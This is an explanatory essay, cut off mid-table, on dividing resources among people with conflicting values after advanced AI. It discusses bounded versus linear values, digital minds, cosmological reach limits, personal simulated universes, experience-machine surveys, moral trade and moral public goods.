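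Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that people who bargain now might get most of what they want from goods they will soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, they would be bargaining over goods they always want more of. This gives Drexler another reason to want an early agreement, though Ana would accept his terms early only if she judged them by her present wants and gave little weight to the libraries.

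### Bounded and unbounded values

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* examines how close in value a wonderful future would come to the best possible one, according to different moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. They define the best feasible future as one at least as good as the top 0.01% of possible outcomes, and they call a future near-best if its value is above 0.9. They then imagine a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live in our solar system, happy, free and at peace, with almost no animal suffering.

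Moral views, like the utility functions described earlier, can be bounded or unbounded. If a view's bound is low enough, common-sense utopia comes close to it, and an illustrative table in the essay gives that utopia a value of 0.8. According to the essay, the most plausible unbounded views are linear. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on a linear view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. A society that filled only the solar system would achieve far less.

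People with these two kinds of value would take very different risks. Suppose they can choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 99.999 per cent chance of extinction. Someone whose values have a low bound would never take the gamble. Someone with linear values would take it, because one chance in 100,000 of 20 billion galaxies is worth about 200,000 galaxies to them, far more than the one solar system they could have for certain. Drexler's argument relies on people becoming more cautious as they have more to lose, but someone with linear values will accept more risk as the possible gain grows.

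Linear values also conflict over how to use each galaxy, as with the two hedonists who have different favourite experiences. On a linear view, the best future contains as many copies as possible of whatever arrangement of matter gives the most value per unit. The essay suggests that this arrangement could be a planet that lasts for ages or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. It also argues that the best uses are probably far better than nearly all others. If so, each hedonist would see the other's half of the universe as mostly wasted.

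A bound doesn't always prevent this. Moorhouse and MacAskill say the most natural bounded view limits the value of the whole universe, including good things that already exist far beyond our reach. Anything humans add is then a tiny step along the curve, so value rises almost in proportion to what we add. With the bounded function used earlier, 50 of 100 units gave 99 per cent of the value of all 100. If a million units elsewhere are already in good use and count towards the same bound, 50 of our 100 units give only 50 per cent of the value we could add. In practice, a person with this view competes like someone with linear values, even though they are satiable in theory.

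The bound can instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Much then depends on whether the view subtracts bad from good before applying the bound or bounds each separately. Suppose it bounds them separately, treats good and bad symmetrically, and considers common-sense utopia more than halfway to the best possible. A single star system full of suffering is then more than halfway to the worst possible. Even if people fill every other star system in reach with happy lives, that one system brings the value of the whole below 0.5.

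If Clara held this view, very little land would be enough for her own needs, but she would want a say over every star system in case somebody filled one with suffering animals. She would worry less about this if she added up good and bad before valuing the total, but that view has the odd result that one extra paradise can take a universe whose good and bad cancel out from worthless to near-best.

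Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a narrow range of plausible moral views would be satisfied with common-sense utopia. But they are asking which views could be correct, and people don't have to act on the correct view. *Convergence and Compromise* says that cosmic linear values are very unusual today and that the people who hold them tend to be altruists. It says these values are likely to become more common as people reflect more and grow richer, but for now Drexler can reply that his argument covers nearly everybody. Whether his argument keeps working depends on how many people come to hold such values and how much power they have.

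### New claimants

The discussion so far has been about a fixed population with growing resources. If the population grew at 2 per cent a year, it would be a thousand times larger in about 350 years, and a thousandfold increase in resources would then leave each person with no more than before.

In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that competition for resources is hard to avoid. Evolution requires only that things reproduce at different rates and that heritable traits affect those rates. The first advanced AI that could copy itself and give its copies a stable design would start a lineage, which would grow exponentially if copies appeared faster than they disappeared. Those with no wish to reproduce would then have to compete with those who do. Schwitzgebel gives the example of a superintelligence that wants to turn a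 mountain into candy when ten thousand others have different plans for it.

Expansion into space doesn't solve the problem. A civilisation that spreads at a constant speed fills a sphere whose volume increases with the cube of time. Between its thousandth and two-thousandth years, the volume grows eightfold. A population growing at 2 per cent a year grows about 400-million-fold over the same period.

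Schwitzgebel doesn't predict that the competition would be violent, since evolution often favors cooperation. He acknowledges that birth rates in rich countries are falling, but thinks this could be temporary. He thinks a world without reproductive competition is probably unstable, because a single fast-growing lineage could restart the competition. A world might avoid this by limiting reproduction, but only as long as the limits were reliably enforced.

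Inheritance rules affect who ends up with less when a population grows. Suppose two families of 100 people each share 100 units of land equally, so everyone has half a unit. The land then grows to 100,000 units, which gives everyone 500. One family grows at 2 per cent a year for 350 years and reaches about 100,000 people, while the other stays at 100. If children inherit only from their own family, each member of the large family is back to about half a unit, and each member of the small one still has 500. If the land is instead divided equally among everyone, each person has about one unit, and nearly all of the small family's land has gone to the large family's descendants.

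Both rules have problems. Under the first, a child's wealth depends on its ancestors' choices, and 100,000 people with half a unit each may not respect the claims of 100 people with 500 each. The second rewards whoever reproduces fastest. Even if everyone alive accepts a bargain when it is made, people born later may not.

Digital minds would make this happen much faster. If their number doubled every year, they would use up a thousandfold gain in resources in ten years. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) expects that such beings, if they exist, will probably far outnumber biological ones. If people own them like any other software, they may be much worse off than they could have been. If they get full rights, including the vote, they could soon hold most of the votes and control how society is run. Someone who thinks human values have special importance might see that as the loss of nearly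 everything worthwhile.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom consider "super-beneficiaries", minds that would get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. For someone who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, the compromise is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90 per cent as good as humans keeping everything, because the economy would be so much larger.

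Keeping 0.01 per cent of the economy would make humans richer than they are now only if the economy grew far more than Drexler's thousandfold expansion, which would leave them with a tenth of what they have now. They would break even after a 10,000-fold expansion and be a hundred times richer after a millionfold one. The division would also have to hold as both the human and digital populations grow. If each new digital mind can claim a share of what humans hold, the 0.01 per cent will shrink, and if none of them can, the newest minds may have very little.

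### How much anyone could reach

A millionfold expansion would need resources beyond the Earth, and the universe puts a limit on those too. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so galaxies that are far enough away recede too fast for anything we send to catch up with them. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives the maximum distance for something that leaves today at the speed of light as

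*R*<sub>max</sub> = ∫ d*t* / *a*(*t*) ≈ 16.6 billion light years

where the integral runs from today into the infinite future. Here *a*(*t*) is the size of space relative to its size now, and *R*<sub>max</sub> measures distances as they are today. As *a*(*t*) grows, each year of travel covers less of today's map, so even an endless journey covers a finite part of it.

Ord puts this distance at 16.5 billion light years and calls everything within it the affectable universe. He estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 per cent of those we can observe, with between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> stars. Much of the matter may be useless, because about 98 per cent of it is either dark matter, which we have little idea how to use, or gas spread thinly between the galaxies. These estimates assume the standard model of cosmology, and the limit might disappear if the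 universe's expansion turned out not to be accelerating.

A civilisation whose ships travel at a constant tenth of the speed of light could reach only a tenth as far in every direction as light could, and therefore a thousandth of the matter. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates how many galaxies probes could reach if they were launched once and then coasted.

| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach |
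|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million |
| 80% | 762 million |
| 99% | 4.13 billion |

These numbers are lower than Ord's partly because the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe. They are also based on a lower density of galaxies.

The total is vast but finite, so people with linear values still have to divide it. People with logarithmic utility also still have a slight incentive to grab more. Ord puts the combined starlight of the affectable universe at about 4 × 10<sup>46</sup> watts, roughly 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> times the power humanity now controls. If A and B expected an expansion of that size, and A would lose all of it if a grab failed, the attempt would still be worthwhile at any chance of failure below about 0.8 per cent.

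The expansion of space gives nobody a strong reason to hurry. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, which is one part in five billion of the total. Waiting ten million years would forfeit about 0.2 per cent. Ord reckons that a delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or what people do with each galaxy, by a proportion even slightly larger than the share lost. People with linear values could therefore negotiate for a very long time with little loss.

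MacAskill warns that the first settlers in space could capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available, and that if whoever arrives first may keep them, ownership could end up in very few hands. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations suggest how quickly this could happen. In their plan, the planet Mercury is taken apart over about 31 years to build a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. The swarm could then take just six hours to power the launch of probes to every galaxy reachable at 80 per cent of light speed, if each probe carries a self-copying machine weighing 30 grams. With a 500-tonne machine it would take 11,400 years, so the result depends heavily on how small such machines can be.

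If the smaller estimate is even roughly right, the first party to control the sun's output could claim most of what anyone will ever own before the others could respond. Such a grab might be unlikely to fail, but Drexler's argument depends on a high chance of failure. Dividing the galaxies equally in advance wouldn't fully solve this. MacAskill notes that, with little scope for trade, many galaxies would go to people who have no use for them or would use them for harm.

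The parties also could not check afterwards what happened in most of the places they had divided. A probe travelling at a fraction *v* of light speed uses up part of the maximum distance on the way out, and its signal home uses up more. Even if every colony sends its signal on arrival, the share of the settled volume that can report back is only 1/(1 + *v*)<sup>3</sup>. This share is half at 26 per cent of light speed, as *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* reports, and about 17 per cent at 80 per cent of light speed. If David promised Clara that his distant galaxies would contain no suffering animals, she would have to make sure before his probes left that the promise would be kept.

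## Giving each person a separate simulated world

Yampolskiy proposes that a superintelligence run an "individual simulated universe" for each person and keep adjusting it to that person's own extrapolated volition, instead of merging people's values. Each universe has to suit only one person, so many people's reflective wishes don't need to agree, as they do under CEV. If David's forest existed only inside a computer and its animals felt nothing, Clara would have no reason to inspect his galaxies.

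People could live as kings, slaves or villains, or as the one selfish person in a world of altruists. Their worlds would not have to be fair or painless, since some people want danger and hardship. *Metaverse*, a 2022 version of the proposal, has an almost identical abstract.

### How the proposal would work

The inhabitants could be uploads (software copies of people's minds) or biological people who experience the simulation while robots look after their bodies. Uploads would be easier to back up, modify or reset to an earlier state, but Yampolskiy thinks biological people are more likely to remain the same person. He also suggests copying someone's mind at several points in their life and giving each copy its own universe.

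The other characters in each world would behave like people but have no conscious experience, like the non-player characters in a video game. If they were conscious, they would have values of their own and might not want to spend their lives in someone else's simulation. The proposal therefore works only if characters without consciousness can remain convincing for a lifetime. Yampolskiy assumes that they can, though philosophers disagree about whether this is possible.

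Yampolskiy thinks people should probably forget that their world is simulated, because believing that nothing outside your own mind is real can be distressing. They could still visit each other's universes and pick up new values there. Two or more people could also share a universe if they accepted a common set of values. A shared universe would suit each of them less well than a private one, so he wants them to have a "divorce" option.

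Another superintelligence would act as an operating system, allocating resources to the universes. Yampolskiy counts it as an advantage that a failure of the AI in charge of one universe would harm only that universe. But this depends on the barriers between universes holding, and a failure of the operating system could harm everyone at once.

Yampolskiy concedes that it is hard to measure how well a universe serves its inhabitant. He suggests asking people while they are inside, showing them a recording afterwards, or letting them try other universes and compare. Ratings collected in these ways are easy to abuse, and a person who has forgotten that they are in a simulation can't report that they mind being in one.

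### Who would be better off

Yampolskiy claims that, compared with a single arrangement for everyone, personal universes are "strictly superior for all possible agents" except those who want other people's values to be served worse.

"Strictly" is too strong, because if the single arrangement were exactly what David wanted, a private universe could be no better for him. The more interesting question is whether the exception covers everyone else who would lose.

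It covers the Nazi and anyone else who wants other people to be frustrated, but it doesn't clearly cover someone who wants to be the richest person alive. A private universe can surround him with poorer neighbours, which is enough if he only wants to feel rich. If he wants to actually own more than anyone else, he is still competing with eight billion people, even though he may not care how well their values are served.

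Prude and Lewd, who disagreed about a scandalous novel, have a similar problem. Lewd's universe could contain a simulated Prude who reads the book and is corrupted by it, while nobody reads it in Prude's universe. But the real Lewd would have the book and the real Prude would not have read it, an outcome both men ranked third out of four.

Clara is harder to classify. She objects if David insists on simulated animals that can suffer, but she doesn't want to frustrate his values for its own sake. She is a counterexample unless the exception covers her, and an exception broad enough to do so would also cover many other people with moral convictions about what happens in someone else's world.

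Lucas Perry raised another case in *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*, a 2021 Future of Life Institute interview. A sadist who wants real victims might find a universe worthless if its characters feel nothing. Yampolskiy replied that he wasn't claiming to have a perfect solution. He thinks most people care less about moral philosophy than about the temperature, the food and whether they live under capitalism or communism.

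A private universe could probably meet most everyday wants. But a mother's wish to see her son is also an everyday want, and she doesn't want to make anyone worse off. If he moves into a universe of his own, hers can contain only an imitation of him.

### The wish to live in the real world

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Once plugged in, they would not know they were in a machine. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. Many philosophers accepted this as a decisive objection to hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it.

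Later experiments made the verdict less clear. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question for 72 American undergraduates, asking them to imagine they had been in the machine all along and could now leave. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2014) compared several versions of the offer. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) reported surveys of American adults recruited online.

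| Experiment | Situation | Respondents | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers 2014 | Nozick's original offer | Students | 16% |
| Weijers 2014 | Choosing for a stranger who has already spent half their life in the machine | Students | 55% |
| De Brigard 2010 | Already inside, nothing known about real life | 24 students | 46% |
| De Brigard 2010 | Already inside, real life is in a maximum-security prison | 24 students | 87% |
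| De Brigard 2010 | Already inside, real life is as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Weijers 2018 | A machine for one person | 140 adults | 42% |
| Weijers 2018 | The same, but family and friends have all entered machines of their own | 101 adults | 68% |

De Brigard and Weijers blame much of the original refusal to enter the machine on status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* supports this with De Brigard's reversed test, in which only 13 per cent chose reality. But those participants were told that their real lives were in prison, which they had good reason to avoid. When participants were told nothing about their real lives, about half wanted to leave the machine. With 24 people in each group, these percentages are very rough.

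Weijers's 2014 experiments separated the influences more carefully. Removing distractions from Nozick's wording raised acceptance by 16 percentage points. Asking people to choose for a stranger added another 12, and saying the stranger had already spent half their life in the machine added 12 more. Weijers concluded that this last version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

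Even if status quo bias explains many of the refusals, those people might still be dissatisfied in a simulation. The philosophers are asking what is good for a person, but satisfying someone's values means giving them what they want, and people attached to their present lives want to keep them. Reflection might weaken that attachment, in which case a person's extrapolated volition would not include it. The experiments don't show how often this would happen.

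Some answers that count as mistakes in the experiments would be sensible objections to Yampolskiy's proposal. About a third of the people who refused to use the machine in Weijers's 2014 study seemed to reject part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Nozick's thought experiment stipulates that the machine works perfectly, but a real one could fail.

The last row of the table comes closest to Yampolskiy's proposal, since everyone the respondent knows has gone into a separate machine. Weijers told respondents to ignore the effects on others and say what would be best for themselves. Acceptance rose from 42 to 68 per cent, which suggests that many people value the real world largely because their friends and family are in it. About a third still refused, and the increase doesn't show that people would welcome the arrangement as a whole. Someone might accept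 a machine only because everyone they love has left, and still prefer that nobody had gone.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Perry also objected that nearly everyone wants the truth, and that private universes would stop people from coming to agree on what is good. Yampolskiy replied that people happily pay for films and novels they know are untrue, and that those who want reality could stay in it.

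Letting people stay in the physical world helps, and it helps more when others leave and free up resources. If Ben moves into a simulation and no longer needs his reservoir, Ana can have all the land. But the remaining conflicts will be among the people who care most about real things. Even if some worshippers accept a perfect replica of the Temple Mount, the others will still argue over the real site.

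Erasing people's memory of entering a simulation would not fully satisfy those who want to live in the real world. They would believe that they have what they want, but full satisfaction, as defined here, depends on the outcome they get and not on what they believe about it.

### Love and friendship with real people

Yudkowsky has argued against artificial romantic partners who feel nothing, even if they were delightful in every other way. He thinks romance is among the most complicated things people do, partly because it involves another mind with its own wishes. Retreating to partners designed to please would greatly simplify one of the richest parts of human life. He thought it would be sad if men and women withdrew to opposite sides of the galaxy with their ideal companions.

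One commenter answered that an artificial partner needn't be easy, just as a chess computer really does play to win. Yudkowsky replied that the human would still lose something, either by being deceived into caring about a person who doesn't exist or by no longer caring whether that person exists. But he admitted that he couldn't show why his wish for humanity to stay together should bind people who don't share it.

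A private universe can't satisfy a desire for one particular person or place. Someone in love with Ben wants Ben himself, just as a worshipper may want a particular hill, but Ben, unlike the hill, has his own wishes about who he is with. This is no argument for keeping people out of private universes if they want them.

Shared universes would let people keep each other's company, but they would have to compromise. Suppose Ana rates a private universe at 80 out of 100, a universe shared with the real Ben on terms they both accept at 90, and one shared with him but arranged entirely to her taste at 100. If Ben rates the equivalent options the same way, they can each get 90 by sharing a universe on terms they both accept. This still requires combining values, but only those of two people.

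The right to leave makes a private universe each person's fallback. If Ben rates his private universe at 95 instead of 80, he leaves, and Ana is left with hers, which she rates at 80. She could try to keep him by arranging more of their shared universe to suit him, but only as long as it is still worth at least 80 to her. As private universes improve, people have less reason to put up with each other. This is close to what Yudkowsky fears, and it could happen without anyone being forced.

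### Nozick's alternative of real communities

Nozick offered an answer to the problem of incompatible ideals at the end of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He asks us to suppose that anyone can create a world by imagining it, and that everyone in it may leave for a world they imagine. A world in which everybody serves you won't last, because your servants will imagine one without you and go there. Nozick also rules out worlds whose description guarantees that the inhabitants want to stay. The only worlds that last are those whose members can't think of another lasting one they would prefer.

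Giving someone simulated companions in a personal universe breaks both rules, because the companions can't leave and their designer has made them want to stay. If they feel nothing, this wrongs nobody, but they also can't provide the company of people who have chosen to be there.

For the real world, Nozick proposed a framework in which people form communities with whatever rules they like. Members may leave, and no community may impose its ideal on the others. He distinguished utopians who would force everyone into one pattern of life, those who would try to persuade everyone but not force them, and those who only want their own kind of community to exist. The framework suits the last group best. Clara could live under it and try to persuade others, but she would have to tolerate David's wilderness.

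Nozick admitted that real communities, unlike imagined worlds, affect their neighbours and take effort to learn about, and that some might keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Real communities also need land and willing members. If one person in a million likes a certain way of life, about 8,000 people alive today might join a community devoted to it. But if only one person likes it, a personal universe may be the only way for that person to live as they wish.

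### The computation budget

Simulated worlds need little land, but they still need computers, energy and time. Yampolskiy writes that Bostrom estimated our galactic supercluster could support "trillions" of such universes. However, the paper he cites, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), counts human lives and gives no figure for universes.

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars.
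2. The energy of each star could power about 10<sup>42</sup> computer operations per second, using technology that researchers had outlined but nobody had built. The total is 10<sup>55</sup>.
3. A human brain performs at most about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, so these computers could run about 10<sup>38</sup> human minds at once.

Bostrom concludes that each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10<sup>38</sup> potential lives. His more cautious estimate, for biological people, is a loss of over ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

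Yampolskiy's number is far too low if a "universe" is one person's mind and the surroundings that person notices. Bostrom thinks convincing surroundings would take little more computation than the mind itself, which would allow roughly 10<sup>38</sup> such universes. If each contained eight billion companions who needed as much computation as real people, there could still be about 10<sup>28</sup>. But if a universe means every particle in a cosmos like ours, Bostrom's calculation doesn't support even one.

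Giving each of the eight billion people alive a private universe with eight billion companions of that kind would use less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation that Bostrom attributes to a single star. If the computers ran only those people's own minds and surroundings, and everyone shared the sun's output equally for the next five billion years, each person could have about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> years of experience. For anyone with satiable values, no proposal comes closer to the abundance Hume described.

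Computation is still finite, so anyone whose values scale linearly with it has a reason to want more. A person who thinks two years of bliss are twice as good as one could run their mind a thousand times faster, which would use a thousand times as much computation per second. The hedonists who disagreed about the best experience are no better off, because they would now compete to fill computers, rather than planets, with their favourite.

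Granting some wishes inside a simulated universe would also use up resources outside it. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's vision of paradises that provide adventure, endless sex or a proof that P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture about the limits of computers. A simulation can easily give a mathematician the feeling of having proved it. But if she wants a real proof, somebody has to find one, which could take any amount of computation, and no proof exists if the conjecture is false.

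Copying people creates the largest claims on computation, and it raises the same problem as inheritance in families that grow at different rates. If Ana and Ben start with half the computation each and Ben makes nine copies of himself, equal shares for every mind would leave Ana with 9 per cent. If the copies must live on Ben's original half, each Ben gets only 5 per cent of the total, and the copies may not feel bound by an agreement that they remember making but that Ben made before they existed.

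Without a limit on copying minds, even abundant resources would soon run out. If eight billion minds doubled in number every year, they would exhaust one star's resources in about 50 years. The rest of the supercluster would last only another 43 years, even if they could reach it instantly.

Yampolskiy lists the allocation of "non-conflicting resources" among his unsolved problems, but people can avoid conflict over resources only if their combined demands stay within the total supply. He also concedes that people with extreme preferences might sabotage other people's universes or the real world, and he leaves securing the computers to future work. He expects the real world to be easier to secure once most people have moved out of it, but the few who stayed would live beside the machines everyone else depended on.

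## Trade and compromise between opposed values

David could put his forest in a private universe, but Clara would still object if the animals in it could suffer. She could offer him something, such as part of her share of the computers, to leave those animals out. This would be a moral trade, an exchange that both sides accept because at least one of them thinks it makes the world morally better. Neither side has to change its mind, so moral trade could work even if reflection never brought people's values together.

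*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, but he usually eats meat because it is slightly more convenient and he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Neither would have done this without the agreement. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost, and Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor by giving up meat, which he will barely miss.

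People who want opposite things can trade as long as they agree about something else. In Ord's example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that campaigns for gun rights, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. If the campaigns are equally effective, the two donations cancel out. Rebecca and Christopher would both rather the $2,000 went to Oxfam, which fights poverty, so they send it there.

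The deal can still work if the donors disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaign is twice as effective as the other's, each sees the two donations together as worth $500 to their own cause. Both should still prefer to give the $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as it does for their cause.

Sometimes no single option leaves both sides better off than they would be without a deal. For example, two people with different moral projects might achieve far more by working together for an afternoon, but each would slightly rather work alone than help with the other's project. Ord suggests that they toss a coin to choose the project. They could also pick one project and have its owner redirect a donation to a cause the other prefers.

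Moral trade is rare in practice, except among politicians, who exchange votes on different bills. Before the 2000 US presidential election, websites matched supporters of Al Gore in safe states with supporters of Ralph Nader in swing states, so that each could vote for the other's candidate where the vote would do more good. In 2012 a site called Repledge offered to match donations to the Democrats with equal donations to the Republicans and send both to charity instead. It closed before any trades took place, presumably because of unresolved legal questions about political donations.

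Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is a lack of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul avoids meat when she isn't there, and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Spot checks can help reassure her on the first point, as can a deposit that Paul forfeits if he breaks the deal. But no contract can establish what he would have done without the deal, and even Paul may not know.

### Why differences help

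Victoria and Paul would have had much less to offer each other if they had cared about the same things to the same degree. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill list differences that could still make trade worthwhile in a technologically mature civilisation. One group may want rocky planets to live on, while another wants to preserve the most beautiful parts of space. Some people may care more about our solar system than about distant galaxies. Some may want resources soon, to benefit people alive today, while others don't mind waiting. People may also differ in their attitude to risks that nobody can remove, such as the chance that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

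In their largest example, most people would be content with something like the common-sense utopia described earlier, while a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way, and the smaller group takes every other galaxy within reach. If there are 20 billion such galaxies, the smaller group loses one part in 20 billion of what it would get by controlling everything. The majority could demand a thousand galaxies instead of one, and the smaller group would still hardly notice. Both sides get nearly the best possible future by their own values.

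This requires the majority to have satiable values and not to mind what happens elsewhere. If many of its members were like Clara, they would want a say over the other galaxies too. The majority must also be willing to bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that, under majority rule, it might instead ban things that only the minority values.

Differences can help even when the two sides seem to want opposite things. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Brian Tomasik, an essayist concerned with reducing suffering, imagines a conflict much like Clara and David's. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of being the first to build an AI powerful enough to impose its values. If victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, each side's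 expected value from the race is 50.

They could instead agree to remove 60 per cent of the animals that suffer, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. The welfarists would keep some animals of every kind and perhaps add robot animals that don't suffer when something eats them. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 per cent as good as victory. Each side would then get 60 per cent of the value of victory for certain, instead of an expected 50 per cent.

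The ecologists' 60 points is an assumption that depends on their caring more about diversity and majestic animals than about the number of animals. If they valued every animal equally, losing 60 per cent of them would leave 40 points, less than they could expect from the race. They might also reject the robots. Tomasik mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was glad to know there were predators in his woods and said he would be less satisfied with "robot beasties".

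The terms of a compromise also depend on each side's power. If the ecologists had an 80 per cent chance of winning, the race would give them an expected 80 and the welfarists 20. Using an illustrative curve, Tomasik calculates that Nash bargaining would raise these to about 88 and 34. He accepts that such a compromise follows "might makes right" and sees no way around this. He therefore advises movements that expect to grow, such as the one to reduce wild-animal suffering, not to settle too early for too little.

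### Hybrid goods and rival gods

Two groups can sometimes do better by using all their resources for the same thing than by dividing them. Two values are resource-compatible if the same resources can satisfy both almost fully at once. A hybrid good is a single use of resources that scores highly on both values. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, so the groups create beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

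A group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom can both gain by compromising. If each has linear values and controls 50 of 100 galaxies, it gets half of what it could get by controlling all of them. If they instead agree to fill every galaxy with beings who are 90 per cent as blissful and 90 per cent as wise as possible, each gets 90 per cent. With equal holdings, the agreement benefits both groups as long as each considers the hybrid more than half as good as its own ideal.

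Hybrid goods can also change the bargaining. Tomasik imagines one AI that wants only paperclips and another, half as powerful, that wants only staples. If they divide 100 units of resources in proportion to power, the stronger AI gets about 67 and the weaker one 33. Suppose someone designs a staple with a paperclip inside, so that each unit spent on staples also yields half a unit's worth of paperclips. The weaker AI could demand 40 units in return for using the new design. The stronger one would then get 60 units' worth of paperclips from its own share and 20 from the other's, for a total of 80 instead of 67.

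Hybrids are hard to find when both sides have linear values and very particular ideals. If the two hedonists with different favourite experiences found a third that each thought only 20 per cent as good as their favourite, they would do better to each spend their own half of the resources on their favourite. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that gains from trade are especially unlikely in cases like this.

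Having similar values doesn't necessarily make compromise easier. For example, Annie and Bob might both think worship is extremely important but worship different gods, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Claudia might both be happy with a monastery in an unspoilt forest. But Annie and Bob agree that no act of worship can honour both gods, so they may gain less from compromising with each other than either could from compromising with Claudia.

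### Goods that many moral views value

Even a perfect hybrid can only double what two equally powerful groups with linear values would get on their own. A hundredfold gain would need a hybrid that was nearly ideal by the standards of a hundred different groups. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, describes how people could gain much more by giving up their private ideals in favour of something they all value a little.

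In their example, each of a million people owns a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill it with simulated copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. The owners' values are linear, and each thinks a galaxy of their own copies is a thousand times as good as one full of happy people.

If everyone creates copies, each person gets one galaxy's worth of what they like best. If everyone creates happy civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies that they value at a thousandth as much, which is worth

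1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

to them. So each is a thousand times better off by their own values, although nobody has their favourite thing. With exactly a thousand people, the two outcomes would be equally good, and with fewer they would do better to create copies.

Happy civilisations are a moral public good here, which is something many people want to exist for moral reasons. Everyone who values them benefits from their existence, whether or not they helped create them. If all the others contribute, the last person gets almost 1,000 from their galaxies whatever she does with hers. Filling her own galaxy with copies adds 1, while filling it with a happy civilisation adds only 0.001, so she is better off creating copies. But everyone else has the same incentive, and if they all follow it, every galaxy is filled with copies, as it was at the start.

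To fund a shared good, people could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, but a single refusal would void it. If 90 per cent is enough, each person can refuse and hope that enough others sign. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor modelled such a contract for 1,000 people who value a dollar spent on the shared good 1 per cent as much as a dollar spent on themselves. It succeeds about a third of the time. In another case, 100 million people would each pay $1 and get $900 worth of benefit, yet the contract has only a 0.001 per cent chance of success. People might also alter their own minds so that they no longer cared about the good and nobody would ask them to pay.

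Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor therefore favour spreading power widely and keeping governments that can tax people to pay for shared moral goods. Taxation solves the free-rider problem, but it can leave people who place no value on a good worse off than under their fallback, because they still have to pay for it. The result may be good by most people's standards but not acceptable to everyone.

They also discuss a more speculative solution, evidential cooperation in large worlds, though they disagree about how large its benefit would be. If the universe contains huge numbers of beings who make decisions much as you do, your choice is evidence about theirs, even if you can never affect them. Choosing to free-ride is then evidence that they will free-ride too, so you can't expect them to contribute while you don't. This argument persuades only people who think a choice can be worth making for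 what it indicates as well as for what it causes.

Even perfect coordination might not change how much people give. Donors today rarely give more when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought, which suggests that they set aside a fixed share of their money for such causes. If shared goods became effectively cheaper, donors would then buy more of them without increasing that share. Coalitions can also form around things that others dislike. In one of the essay's examples, a coalition leaves large parts of space as nature preserves. These are worthless in the essay's view, but if they contained animals that could suffer, Clara would consider them far worse than a galaxy full of copies of David.

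### Agreements before the outcome is known

Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists can gain by settling while neither knows who will win. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse works out how large this gain could be. He imagines that the United States and China each have a 50 per cent chance of getting far enough ahead in AI to take nearly all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. The two countries could instead agree to take 5,000 units each.

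Moorhouse assumes that utility is logarithmic and uses logarithms to base 10, so each tenfold increase in resources adds one point. Without a deal, each side's expected utility is

½ log<sub>10</sub>(10,000) + ½ log<sub>10</sub>(1) = ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2

The gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, which would also give a utility of 2. The deal gives each side fifty times those 100 units.

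The calculation is very different for other values.

| Utility of *r* units | Certain units worth as much as the gamble | Units under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| log<sub>10</sub> *r* | 100 | 5,000 |
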